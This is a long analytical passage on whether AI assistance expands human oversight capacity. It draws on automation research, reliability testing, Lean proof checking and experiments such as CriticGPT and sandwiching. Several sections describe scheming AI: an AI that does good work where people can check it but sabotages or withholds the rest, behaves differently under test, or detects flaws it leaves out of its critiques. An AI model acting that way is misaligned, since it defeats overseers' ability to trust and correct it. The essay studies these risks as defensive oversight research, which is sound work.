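In Wentworth's main example, somebody asks a language model whether people will be happy with the outcome of a plan it has just proposed. A colleague inspects the model's internals and finds no sign of deception, so their boss decides to trust the answer. But the model had only predicted what text usually follows such a question, and its reply had nothing to do with the plan. Nobody checked for this, so they don't know that anything failed. Trial and error cannot help them because they have no reason to try again. Wentworth thinks better interfaces would prevent some mistakes, but whoever designs the interface has to know which mistakes to prevent.

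A critical review of the essay, posted on the same forum, repeated the optimists' argument that checking is easier than producing. If that were mostly false, the reviewer argued, someone who solved AI alignment could not persuade anyone that the solution was right, and a wrong solution would do just as well in public debate. This seems correct, and it is enough to show that people can get some value from work they could not have done. The reviewer also conceded that an AI might learn to explain things clearly on topics where people can grade its explanations but still explain badly on other topics, and that a reckless company could consult its AI and then carry out the reckless plan it suggests.

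Wentworth's remedy is for the client to learn more. He thinks even partial knowledge helps, because a somewhat better-informed client is somewhat more likely to catch the error. If he is right, the value of AI assistance depends on the reviewer's expertise, and research on automation gives reason to expect that expertise to decline.

### Skills that fade

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied the operators of mostly automated industrial plants. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she observed that designers automate a task because they consider the operator unreliable, then ask the same operator to check that the automation is working. She called this job "impossible."

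People cannot watch a screen where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour, however motivated they are. A plant therefore needs an automatic alarm, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to log the readings does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Operators also lose track of a process's current state when they do not control it. In plants run by hand, operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who takes over suddenly in an emergency has no chance to do this.

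Operators' skills also decline, while the need for skill rises because operators take over only when something unusual has happened. Bainbridge suspected that the first automated plants worked as well as they did because the people monitoring them had been manual operators. Later generations would not have those skills. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to intervene, may require the largest investment in training.

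An engineer who relies on AI review is in a similar position. The assistant catches the routine faults, so the engineer is left with the rare and difficult ones and gets less practice at finding faults of any kind. Senior engineers can still draw on years of writing and reading code by hand, but a new recruit may never have done much of either. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers who learned a programming library with AI help understood it less well.

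The comparison is imperfect, because a plant operator may have seconds to act, whereas an engineer can usually leave a change unmerged until they understand it. Bainbridge's remedies are also feasible. She suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, and an engineering team could likewise review some changes each week with the assistant switched off. She also wanted computers to reach decisions using methods and at a speed that the operator could follow, even if this was less efficient. A company that adopted AI review to go faster might find this second remedy harder to accept.

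### Oversight in name only

A company can keep its reviewers long after they have lost the time or knowledge to review. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) call it "fictional human oversight" when people supervise on paper but lack the practical capacity for independent judgment. They argue that under pressure, review turns into confirmation. The reviewer reads the recommendation and approves it if nothing looks obviously wrong.

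Kasneci and Kasneci note that approval records can't show whether oversight is working, because when people approve most outputs unchanged, the model may be very good or the reviewers may not really be checking. They recommend a minimum time for safety-critical reviews, access to the original evidence and not just a summary, and regular tests of how many deliberately planted errors reviewers find. Their paper is a perspective piece with no new data, so it describes how oversight can become a formality but doesn't measure how often that happens.

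Naito reaches a similar conclusion from volume alone. In his model, review becomes nominal when three conditions hold together: people remain accountable for errors, their capacity grows slowly, and anyone can submit more work at little cost. He also calculates how much time a better tool would buy. If the load grows at a yearly rate *g* and capacity is otherwise fixed, multiplying capacity by *k* delays the point of overload by

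ln *k* / ln(1 + *g*) years.

When the volume of work to review grows 30% a year, doubling reviewers' capacity offsets 2.6 years of growth. If the eightfold rise in code merged per engineer at Anthropic took about two years, the volume doubled about every eight months, and an assistant that doubled reviewers' capacity would offset only about eight months of growth.

Naito calls his constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis, and lines of code are a poor measure of review work. His formula also treats the assistant as a one-time improvement. If assistants get better every year, review capacity could grow at a compound rate, and under his formula the load would never overtake it as long as capacity grew at least as fast. Optimists would say they expect capacity to keep up in this way.

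### The backlog that never came

When an unaided reviewer falls behind, the backlog annoys people, and a manager has to hire more reviewers, slow the work down, or openly decide to skip some checks. Suppose a reviewer who spends an hour on each item has a full workload of 40 items a week, and that the number of items doubles every eight months. Without an assistant, a queue forms within weeks. With an assistant that allows six-minute reviews, the queue stays empty for a little over two years, until there are 400 items a week. After sixteen months, the reviewer has only fifteen minutes for each item. At some point in those two years the reviewer stops understanding what they approve, but no particular date marks the change, and the dashboard shows every item reviewed on time.

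Counts of detected errors can be equally misleading. Suppose an organisation receives 1,000 items, 10% of them flawed, and its reviewers catch 80% of the flaws. They find 80 and miss 20. Later it receives 4,000 items, with the same share flawed, and its hurried reviewers catch only 20% of the flaws, so they again find 80 but miss 320. Naito points out that institutions respond to the errors they detect, and in this example that number has not changed.

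Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial plants. Automatic control can "camouflage" a fault by compensating for it, so operators see steady readings until the fault is too large to correct. She wanted automatic systems to fail in obvious ways.

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, give reasons to doubt that reviewers will notice their own confusion. They define an illusion of understanding as a false belief about how well one understands something. People make sense of a complicated world by relying on what others in their group know, and Messeri and Crockett argue that scientists are beginning to extend this trust to AI tools. A scientist who has read a clear AI summary can then mistake the tool's apparent grasp of a paper for their own.

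They also describe how one use of AI creates demand for another. Tools that generate and analyse data lead to more papers, which overload peer reviewers, and the overload makes it more attractive to have AI judge papers. They warn of a phase of science "in which we produce more but understand less". Their argument draws on earlier psychological research, and they did not test whether scientists who use AI overrate their understanding.

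Remarks by people at AI companies fit the pattern, although a few remarks cannot show how common it is. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, posting as roon, who wrote that staff have no real choice but to ask a second copy of the company's Astra model to read what the first has written, and that "even 1-1.5 generations ago people were reading the code". They also quote an Anthropic employee who describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

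The argument assumes that managers would have treated a backlog as a warning. Many would have told their reviewers to hurry instead, and would have gotten shallow reviews without the benefit of an assistant. An assistant can also improve understanding, for example by pointing a reviewer to the one file that explains a change. A company can replace the warning a backlog would have given by seeding errors or by checking what its reviewers know without the assistant's help. But someone has to decide to pay for these tests, whereas a backlog appears even if nobody wants to see it.

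### If the assistant were perfectly honest

If B always reported what it had found and how sure it was, and never misled anyone, much of the circularity objection would disappear. People would not have to worry that B was covering for A, only about how often B was mistaken. But they would still have to establish that B was honest, and an honest assistant with the same blind spots as A would report that it had found no problems.

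Even with an honest and capable assistant, engineers would continue to lose skill, and probably faster. Bainbridge's operators lost their abilities because the automation worked. Such an assistant would give engineers even less reason to practise and fewer surprises to learn from.

The hidden limit would mostly remain too. Messeri and Crockett argue that neither more sophisticated models nor preventing errors would cure illusions of understanding, and that more convincing tools may make them worse. An assistant can describe the code accurately, but only questioning the reviewer would show what they understood. A tool could require reviewers to answer questions before approving a change, though a company that bought it to save time might well turn that feature off.

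Outside the fields where a machine can check the answer, AI-assisted evaluation still requires people who can judge without help. They have to write the seeded errors, settle whether a disputed finding is a real flaw, and notice when the assistant begins to miss a new kind of fault. So even if the assistant is honest and usually right, the engineer's having become a poor judge of code can matter to someone who wants only correct verdicts.

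## The case that tested reliability can replace human understanding

Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still disagree about how the drugs cause unconsciousness. Hospitals rely on the drugs anyway because doctors know roughly how often patients die or wake up during an operation. People who hold the third position think AI output can earn trust in the same way. They argue that an engineer who cannot explain a code change may still approve it responsibly if someone has measured how often the process that wrote and checked it goes wrong. On this view, oversight capacity can grow without anyone understanding more.

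A longer record without failures is stronger evidence of reliability. If a process fails with probability *p* each time, independently, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100 therefore takes about 300 tests without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. These results apply to later cases only if those cases resemble the tested ones and the process works the same way when nobody is scoring it. Anaesthetics meet these conditions well, but it is much less clear that AI systems do.

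### Judging the work or judging its source

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, distinguishes two kinds of evaluation in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend). In output-focused evaluation, people examine the work itself, with or without AI help. In process-focused evaluation, they examine what produced it, including the AI and how its developers made it. Most real evaluation mixes the two, as when a firm reads some of a coding agent's changes and also considers the agent's past record.

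Process-focused evaluation matters most where people are bad at judging the work itself. Carlsmith thinks it is an open question how much AI help can improve people's ability to judge outputs, and he doubts it would let ordinary crowd workers evaluate new string theory research. But people can score an AI on tasks where they can check the answers, study how its behaviour changes from one type of task to another, and use this to predict how it will do where they can't check. He calls this behavioural science, and thinks it can be extremely powerful even without much insight into the model's internals, as long as the AI isn't deliberately distorting the evidence.

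His essay also considers which research people can check by its results. Some research, including a lot of research on making AI more capable, can be judged by a single number, such as a model's score after a new training method. In what he calls normal science, researchers ask whether the data fit a hypothesis, what new predictions follow and whether the mathematics is right. He is optimistic about automating the large part of alignment research that works this way, because people have a good record of evaluating normal science. Other alignment questions are closer to philosophy. Nobody can run an experiment to settle whether a proposed definition of honesty is the right one to train for, so people have to judge the answer by reasoning, and their record at that is much weaker.

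Carlsmith would therefore automate the checkable research first, then use a large amount of that AI labour to test and improve the methods for evaluating the rest. He describes an arrangement that keeps people involved, in which automated research continues while people evaluate it as it appears and intervene only when they find a problem.

### How a small program certifies a proof

A mathematical proof checked by computer is the clearest case of relying on work that nobody has read. Lean, a proof assistant that is also a programming language, treats a mathematical statement as a type and a proof as a program of that type. For example, a proof of "if A and B are true, then B and A are true" is a program that receives a proof of A and a proof of B and returns them in the opposite order. Lean checks that the program returns what the statement requires, much as a compiler checks that a function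 meant to return a date does not return a word. The proof of a famous theorem is a much larger program of the same sort.

A small part of Lean, the kernel, makes this final check. Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe the design in *Lean*, notes from an MIT course, as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. A person who trusts the kernel doesn't have to trust the proof's author, whether that is a professor, an AI, or an AI trying to deceive people.

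Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that AI models are statistical while Lean's checker follows rules literally, so using one to check the other is less circular than it sounds. Programmers have also written the checker in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one, and Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example of a mismatch on the Xena blog, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Here is an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem:

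for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. That mistake does little harm, because Lean would reject any attempted proof. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is worse. If the author had accidentally restricted a, b and c to odd numbers, the statement would be trivially true, because the sum of two odd numbers is even. Lean would accept a proof of it, and a careless reader might think an AI had proved Fermat's Last Theorem.

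Checking the statement can be a large job too. The company Axiom recently announced an AI-written Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The meaning of its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Many of these are not in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, which is checked by human experts. Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have carefully checked the new definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the exceptional cases in the list. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it, presumably because a wrong definition would usually have made the theorem false.

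### The proofs of 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by AI. Buzzard says around 45% came with some Lean code, though he also counts 290 such theorems, which would be 40%. In about 38 of the 290, the code does not state the manuscript's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One manuscript claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. That leaves roughly 250 manuscripts, about a third of the release, whose main result may have a machine-checked proof. When Buzzard wrote in November, nobody had run the necessary tests systematically, although he had no reason to expect failures. A sign error had already forced the retraction of three manuscripts that had no Lean code.

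Mathematicians examined the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, much more closely. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no ordinary paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the proof and listed the checks behind that verdict.

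People had settled the formal statement and added it to Mathlib before the AI proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described the project that formalised it. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly this statement. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have been formally proved, relative to set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT also found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a hidden extra assumption.

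These precautions respond to real weaknesses. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits showed Lean marking a bogus proof as checked because of a bug that Lean's developers have since fixed. cr.yp.to's *Verifying leangoppa* (2023) warns that Lean is a general-purpose programming language, so malicious code anywhere in a project can spoil the verification. A user who simply runs the project is trusting much more than a small kernel. The Lean and Mathlib communities dealt with this by running the checkers on an inert export of the proof, which malicious code in the source files could not affect.

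On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions of the proof. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* gives the original length as 17.4 million lines and reports that volunteers who tried to strip out unused code could remove only about 8%. Sernau expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, simplified it, and repackaged it. One version has about 300,000 lines and includes notes for human readers. The other has about 76,000, a cut of 99.6%. Rewriting a proof so drastically would normally risk introducing errors, but the kernel would reject a version with a broken step.

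A shorter proof is also easier for outsiders to check. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's earlier 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he had to borrow a 96-core machine from the company. The compact Riemann proof builds in an hour or two on an ordinary computer. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, finished checking it on November 26 and found no errors, and that Sutherland's independent checks also succeeded. The communities' joint statement predates the compact version and covers only the original.

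Mathematicians had a well-supported answer within a day on whether the hypothesis was true, but they are still waiting for an explanation of why. ITHome reports that, according to the notes published with the shorter versions, Claude wrote all the code and no mathematician has read it through. Rubinstein's explanation of the ideas, which he is writing with help from three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by November 22 and still had gaps. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge conceded his account of the steps Claude worked out "might make zero sense". Brian Conrad of Stanford, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Running a proof checker again would not answer his complaint, which is about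 understanding.

### Questions with no formal statement

Most of what a reviewer needs to know cannot be stated formally. Nobody can write in Lean that a code change does what customers need, or that an agent is not hiding a fault from its overseers. Even where a proof is possible, the theorem may cover less than it seems to. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes an AI that converted zlib, a data-compression library, into Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. That guarantee is valuable, but a program that returned every file unchanged would also satisfy the theorem. The rest of the assurance has to come from tests such as zlib's test suite, which the AI's version also passed.

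Defenders can reply that a count of errors is enough without a theorem, just as hospitals use anaesthetics without one. Where events eventually show whether a judgment was right, an organisation can record how often its judgments were wrong. Where they don't, it can plant errors deliberately and count how many are caught. Carlsmith adds that companies hoping to automate many kinds of valuable work face the same difficulty, so a lot of effort will go into solving it. He admits that mistakes in other fields may matter less, and that the solutions may arrive too late for alignment research.

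### When the record stops applying

A record of reliability applies only to the system that was tested and the type of work it was tested on. A developer that replaces its model every few months must either repeat its 30,000 tests or assume that the new model fails about as often as the old one. The tests are also limited to work that people can check, although people most need the AI to be reliable on work they can't.

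The behavioural science that Carlsmith recommends is meant to narrow this gap. Researchers could, for example, measure how often an AI errs on problems that students can grade, then on problems that only specialists can grade, and see whether the first result predicts the second. If such predictions kept coming true, it would be reasonable to rely on the next one. It would still be an extrapolation, and a weaker one if the new task differed more from the old ones.

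A system can also behave differently under test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted. Researchers found this out by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. The equivalent for AI is to test it in conditions it cannot tell apart from real use. This is harder than measuring exhaust, because someone also has to know the right answer to the real work.

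Carlsmith calls this danger scheming, in which an AI works against its overseers in pursuit of power. A scheming AI might do good work where people can check it and sabotage the rest, or withhold good research it could have done. He sees three ways forward. Scheming may not arise in the AIs people want to use, people may learn to detect and prevent it, or they may get good research out of a scheming AI anyway. He calls the last option quite scary and thinks it probably requires strong output-focused evaluation. Lean provides that in mathematics, since its kernel checks a dishonest author's proof as strictly as anyone else's, but philosophical questions about alignment have nothing comparable.

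### Understanding and control

Some people think a thoroughly tested system could still be too far beyond human understanding. In a November 2026 proposal to limit how capable AI becomes relative to people, OpenAI argues that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". It adds that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

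The worry about trusting tested reliability without understanding is easier to see with an agent than with a proof. People choose what a proof should prove, and it does nothing until somebody uses it. An agent that runs a company's servers keeps acting, often in situations nobody specified. Its owners may know that its past decisions turned out well without knowing what it will do next or what instruction would change its behavior.

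Defenders might answer that people already control things they don't understand. An airline passenger may know nothing about jet engines, and a client can dismiss a lawyer without knowing the law. But in those cases somebody else understands the engine or the law, and with a very capable AI there may be nobody who does. Anaesthetics are a better example, since even specialists can't fully explain how they work. But the drugs don't change every few months, and they can't act differently during a trial. OpenAI's position leaves some room for tested reliability, because it would let the limits evolve as confidence in safety and alignment techniques grows.

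## Whether reviewers catch more errors with AI critiques

An experiment can settle part of the disagreement over AI assistance by testing whether reviewers find more errors with an AI's critique than without it. Researchers give some reviewers an output with an AI's critique and others only the output, then count the real errors each group finds. They also have to score the AI alone to learn what the reviewers contribute.

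Suppose a reviewer alone finds 40 of 100 errors, the AI alone finds 70, and the two together find 70. Assistance almost doubles what the reviewer catches, but the reviewer adds nothing to the AI's total. Whether assistance looks useful therefore depends on whether the pair is compared with the reviewer or with the AI.

### More flaws, and more false ones

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained GPT-3-style language models to criticise summaries of short texts, using critiques written by people as examples. They then asked paid labellers to read a summary of one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story, and write down every criticism they could think of. Some labellers also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could insert with a click and then edit.

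Labellers who saw the model's critiques listed about 50% more flaws and took hardly any longer. When the model itself had written the summary, unaided labellers found something to criticise in 54% of cases and assisted labellers in 78%. With assistance, the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

Labellers may accept a plausible critique that is wrong, so a longer list of criticisms is not necessarily better. To test for this, Saunders and colleagues had some people write summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw and record what it was. Labellers found the flaw 27% of the time unaided and 45% of the time with AI critiques. The people who had planted the flaws also judged whether each of the other criticisms was valid, and accepted 73% of those from unaided labellers and 71% of those from assisted ones. With assistance, valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and these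 figures imply that invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to about 0.39.

Assisted labellers took most of their criticisms from the model and edited only 15% of those. They wrote about half as many of their own as unaided labellers did, perhaps because the model had already listed the obvious ones. They found more major and critical flaws, but the largest increase was in minor flaws.

These results support the optimists, within limits. The task was easy enough to finish in about ten minutes, but labellers still missed more than half of the hidden flaws with help. If an organisation required reviewers to catch 80% of such flaws, neither group would have met the standard, so the assistance would have added no oversight capacity. If it required 40%, only the assisted group would have met the standard.

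### A critic trained on planted bugs

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues tried a similar approach on computer code with CriticGPT, a much stronger model from the GPT-4 family. To get training examples with known bugs, they paid contractors to insert bugs into Python code that ChatGPT had written. In one example, a function was supposed to create several separate lists. The contractor changed it so that every entry pointed to the same list, so editing one would edit them all.

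After adding a bug, the contractor described it as if they had caught it in code review. They also checked that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers did not strictly enforce this rule. The contractor then ranked four critiques of the code, three from AI models and one based on the contractor's own description. OpenAI used these rankings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

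Planting the bugs made the rankings more reliable. When two people compared critiques of ordinary code, they often disagreed about which was better, because neither knew what was wrong with the code. They agreed more often when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained without planted bugs performed much worse.

CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than contractors did when they reviewed the code themselves. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, followed by unfamiliarity with particular Python libraries and the difficulty of some of the bugs. They add that one could surely find people who outperform the model.

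The paper's best-known figure comes from bugs that ChatGPT had introduced itself and that a human rater had already noticed. Contractors who did not know the source of each critique preferred CriticGPT's to a person's in 63% of comparisons. Human critics had a better chance with these bugs than with the planted ones, because someone had already spotted them. The 63% measures how often contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique, not the share of bugs it found.

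CriticGPT also looked for mistakes in ChatGPT's training data, mostly on tasks that did not involve code. It reviewed answers that one person had rated "flawless", and when it claimed to find a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the critique pointed to a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second reviewers who had no critique gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

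The two percentages describe different sets of answers, because the 24% covers only those that CriticGPT had flagged. They still suggest that a reviewer checking flagged answers would find about four times as many serious problems as one checking answers at random. Some of the difference might come from critiques persuading reviewers that sound answers were flawed, and there was no independent record of which answers were flawed to check this against. In 76% of the flagged cases, reviewers did not substantially lower the rating.

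### What the person added

McAleese and colleagues also tested contractors working with CriticGPT. Each contractor began with a critique written by CriticGPT and could keep, edit or delete its comments, or add more. The resulting critiques were much more complete than the ones contractors wrote alone, but about as complete as CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's critiques, though more than the ones contractors wrote alone.

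The contractors' edits suggest why. They often kept CriticGPT's comments unchanged or deleted them, but seldom added new ones. They contributed mostly by removing bad comments.

Suppose 10 of 100 code changes contain a serious bug. An AI critic finds 8 of these bugs and also reports bugs in 30 sound changes. A contractor reads the reports, keeps the 8 real ones and throws out 25 of the false ones. The developers now have 5 false alarms to investigate instead of 30, which could save them days of work, but they still don't know about the other 2 bugs.

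The critic could also make fewer false claims without a person's help. McAleese and colleagues generated many critiques for each piece of code and could choose to favour longer or shorter ones. Shorter critiques contained fewer invented bugs but missed more real ones. For a given level of completeness, the pairs made fewer false claims than the critic alone. So the contractors improved on what the researchers could get by adjusting the critic, though not by finding more bugs.

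This finding is less certain than the one about planted bugs because it relies on raters' opinions of which bugs were invented, and they agreed less about that than about whether a critique mentioned a known bug. Raters also didn't prefer the pairs' critiques overall to those CriticGPT wrote alone. They chose the pairs' critiques over an unaided contractor's in 60% of comparisons and CriticGPT's in 63%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

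This experiment partly supports the view that AI assistance only shifts trust to the critic. If contractors rarely look beyond the critic's list, the number of bugs a contractor and critic catch together depends almost entirely on the critic. But the contractors also rejected many of the critic's claims.

### People who knew what the model did not

An earlier experiment found that people could add more. It used a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 as a way to study the supervision of AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Researchers choose a task on which an AI does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get good answers out of the AI without help from experts, and the experts then judge how well they did. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training would have to get a language model to give only sound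 medical advice, without consulting a doctor or a textbook.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* tested a simplified version. Five people answered multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams. Another five answered questions about short stories of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Both groups could chat with a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model. No experts took part, because the researchers already had the correct answers.

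The average person working with the model scored about ten percentage points higher than the best the researchers could get from the model alone, and much higher than people without help. People using the model learned to trust it on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each answer choice in a new conversation and looked for contradictions. For the stories, they asked the model to quote the passage that supported its answer, which they could then find in the text.

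These habits help explain why people added more here than in the CriticGPT experiment. They could often tell when the model was wrong without knowing the answer, because it contradicted itself or could not produce a quotation. The CriticGPT contractors began with a finished critique. Bowman and colleagues also cite earlier research finding that people and AI do worse together when the AI answers before the person has tried the problem. The model here was also a weak one from 2022, which left people more mistakes to correct than a stronger model would have.

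There are several reasons not to read too much into the result. The researchers told participants the correct answer after each question, so participants could learn which methods worked. Someone supervising a more capable system would have no such feedback. Participants also became more confident with the model's help. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. A confidence-weighted vote of their answers gave almost certain answers to 84 of the 100 exam questions, but about 16 of those 84 were wrong.

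The researchers also left out one of the five people in each group for doing much better than the others without help. One scored 84% on the exam questions, and the other scored 89% on the stories. The design requires people who know less than the model, so including them would have broken it. But both scored higher alone than the remaining participants did with the model's help, even when the researchers combined the four assisted answers by vote. The researchers could not rule out cheating, although they thought the two were very good at trivia and speed-reading. If so, choosing a better reviewer improved accuracy more than giving an average one an assistant.

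### Flaws that the critic does not report

Reviewers seldom add to a critic's list of errors, so it matters whether the critic reports every error it can detect. Saunders and colleagues compared asking a model whether a summary contained a flaw, yes or no, with asking it for a written critique, which a person could check.

To compare the model's yes-or-no answers with its written critiques, researchers had the model write two summaries and used each method to choose the better one. If the yes-or-no answers led to better choices, the model must have been detecting signs of bad work that its critiques didn't convey to the person. The yes-or-no answers did lead to better choices for summaries and a kind of logic puzzle, and the gap for summaries was about as large in bigger models as in smaller ones. For addition and reading-comprehension questions, the critiques led to better choices.

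The gap may exist even if the model concealed nothing. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognise a careless labeller's writing style and expect a flaw without having found one. McAleese and colleagues trained separate classifiers to predict whether code contained a planted bug, and found that they were a poor guide to what a critic could do. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. So nobody yet has a reliable measure of how much a model detects but leaves out of its critiques.

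This uncertainty matters most for reviews that report no problems, because they give the reviewer nothing to check. More encouragingly, Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote better critiques of their own work, even though their mistakes were harder to find.

### From finding flaws to reaching the right verdict

In the one experiment that directly tested whether reading about more flaws leads people to better decisions, McAleese and colleagues found that AI critiques made no significant difference. Contractors were shown two solutions to a hard programming-contest problem, one that had passed the contest's tests and one that had failed. They had twenty minutes to pick the correct one without running the code, and some also had an AI critique of each solution.

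McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic didn't have enough computing power. They had to sample many ChatGPT attempts to find coding problems that had both a correct and a subtly wrong solution, but they asked the critic for only one critique. Another explanation is that a critic that often invents bugs will criticize both solutions, which does not help a person choose between them. The planted-bug experiments would not expose this weakness, because nearly all the code in them was faulty.

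Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, tested AI assistance on work closer to professional review. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which each spent up to seven hours checking a published social science paper. The teams had to reproduce some of the paper's results from the original data and code, look for errors in the code, and suggest additional tests of the conclusions. Thirty-three teams used no AI, 35 could use ChatGPT however they liked, and 35 had to work through ChatGPT.

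The events took place between February and November 2024, and the teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, became available that year, but according to the study's working paper, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (2025), it couldn't process files and was of little use.

Nearly all the teams without AI (94%) and with optional AI (91%) reproduced the results. This is a weak test of assistance, because the organisers had already reproduced all the results with only minor adjustments, and most teams could do so without help. Teams without AI found more major errors, those that could affect the paper's claims, with an average of 1.70 against 0.74 for AI-assisted teams. The assisted teams found slightly more minor errors, 1.40 against 1.00, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

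The assisted reviewers found fewer than half as many of the errors that mattered most, and the study does not establish why. In focus groups the following spring, assisted participants said they had given ChatGPT small tasks, such as locating files and writing routine code, and made the conceptual decisions themselves. If so, they did not simply hand over the search for errors, and may have spent time on the chatbot that the other teams spent reading code. Teams that made more use of ChatGPT found more errors, but the groups were too small for this to be good evidence.

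The result has limited reach because ChatGPT was a general chatbot, not a critic trained to find bugs, and participants had only an hour's training in how to use it. The advantage of the teams without AI also came partly from those using the statistics program Stata, who found more major errors than any other group. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that people always review better with AI help. Participants in assisted teams said that ChatGPT had sped up their work, but their recorded times did not differ significantly from those of teams without it.

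### Three baselines side by side

The results are easier to compare with the person, the AI and the pair in separate columns.

| Study and measure | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues, hidden flaws found | 27% | – | 45% |
| Bowman and colleagues, exam questions answered correctly | 57% | 66% | 75% |
| Bowman and colleagues, story questions answered correctly | 49% | 67% | 77% |
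| McAleese and colleagues, critique preferred to an unaided person's | 50% (by definition) | 63% | 60% |
| Brodeur and colleagues, results reproduced | 94% | 37% (AI-led) | 91% |
| Brodeur and colleagues, major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.23 (AI-led) | 0.74 |

The 37% for AI-led teams in the middle column needs a qualification. Those teams included people, but they were forbidden to read the paper or look at the code and data. They uploaded everything to ChatGPT, followed its instructions, and ran its code on their own computers when it could not. They resemble Wentworth's client, who has to rely on an expert whose work he can't follow. Brodeur and colleagues describe the figure as a lower bound on what an autonomous AI system could do.

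People did better with AI assistance than alone in all of these experiments except the one on social science papers. The table offers much less evidence that adding a person improves on the AI alone. Only Bowman and colleagues found that a person and an AI together gave more correct answers than either did alone, and that result comes from eight people and one model from 2022. Contractors working with CriticGPT made fewer false claims than it did alone, but they didn't miss fewer bugs. Brodeur and colleagues note that in earlier experiments on decision-making, people with AI help often did no better than the AI alone, and sometimes did worse because they trusted it too much or too little.

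Comparing assisted reviewers with unaided ones tests whether assistance adds oversight capacity. A company that wants to know whether its reviewers do more than pass on an AI's verdict needs to compare their assisted performance with the AI's alone. Someone who would accept tested reliability in place of understanding might be content with assisted reviewers who only match the AI, if somebody has measured how often the AI is right.

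### Since GPT-4

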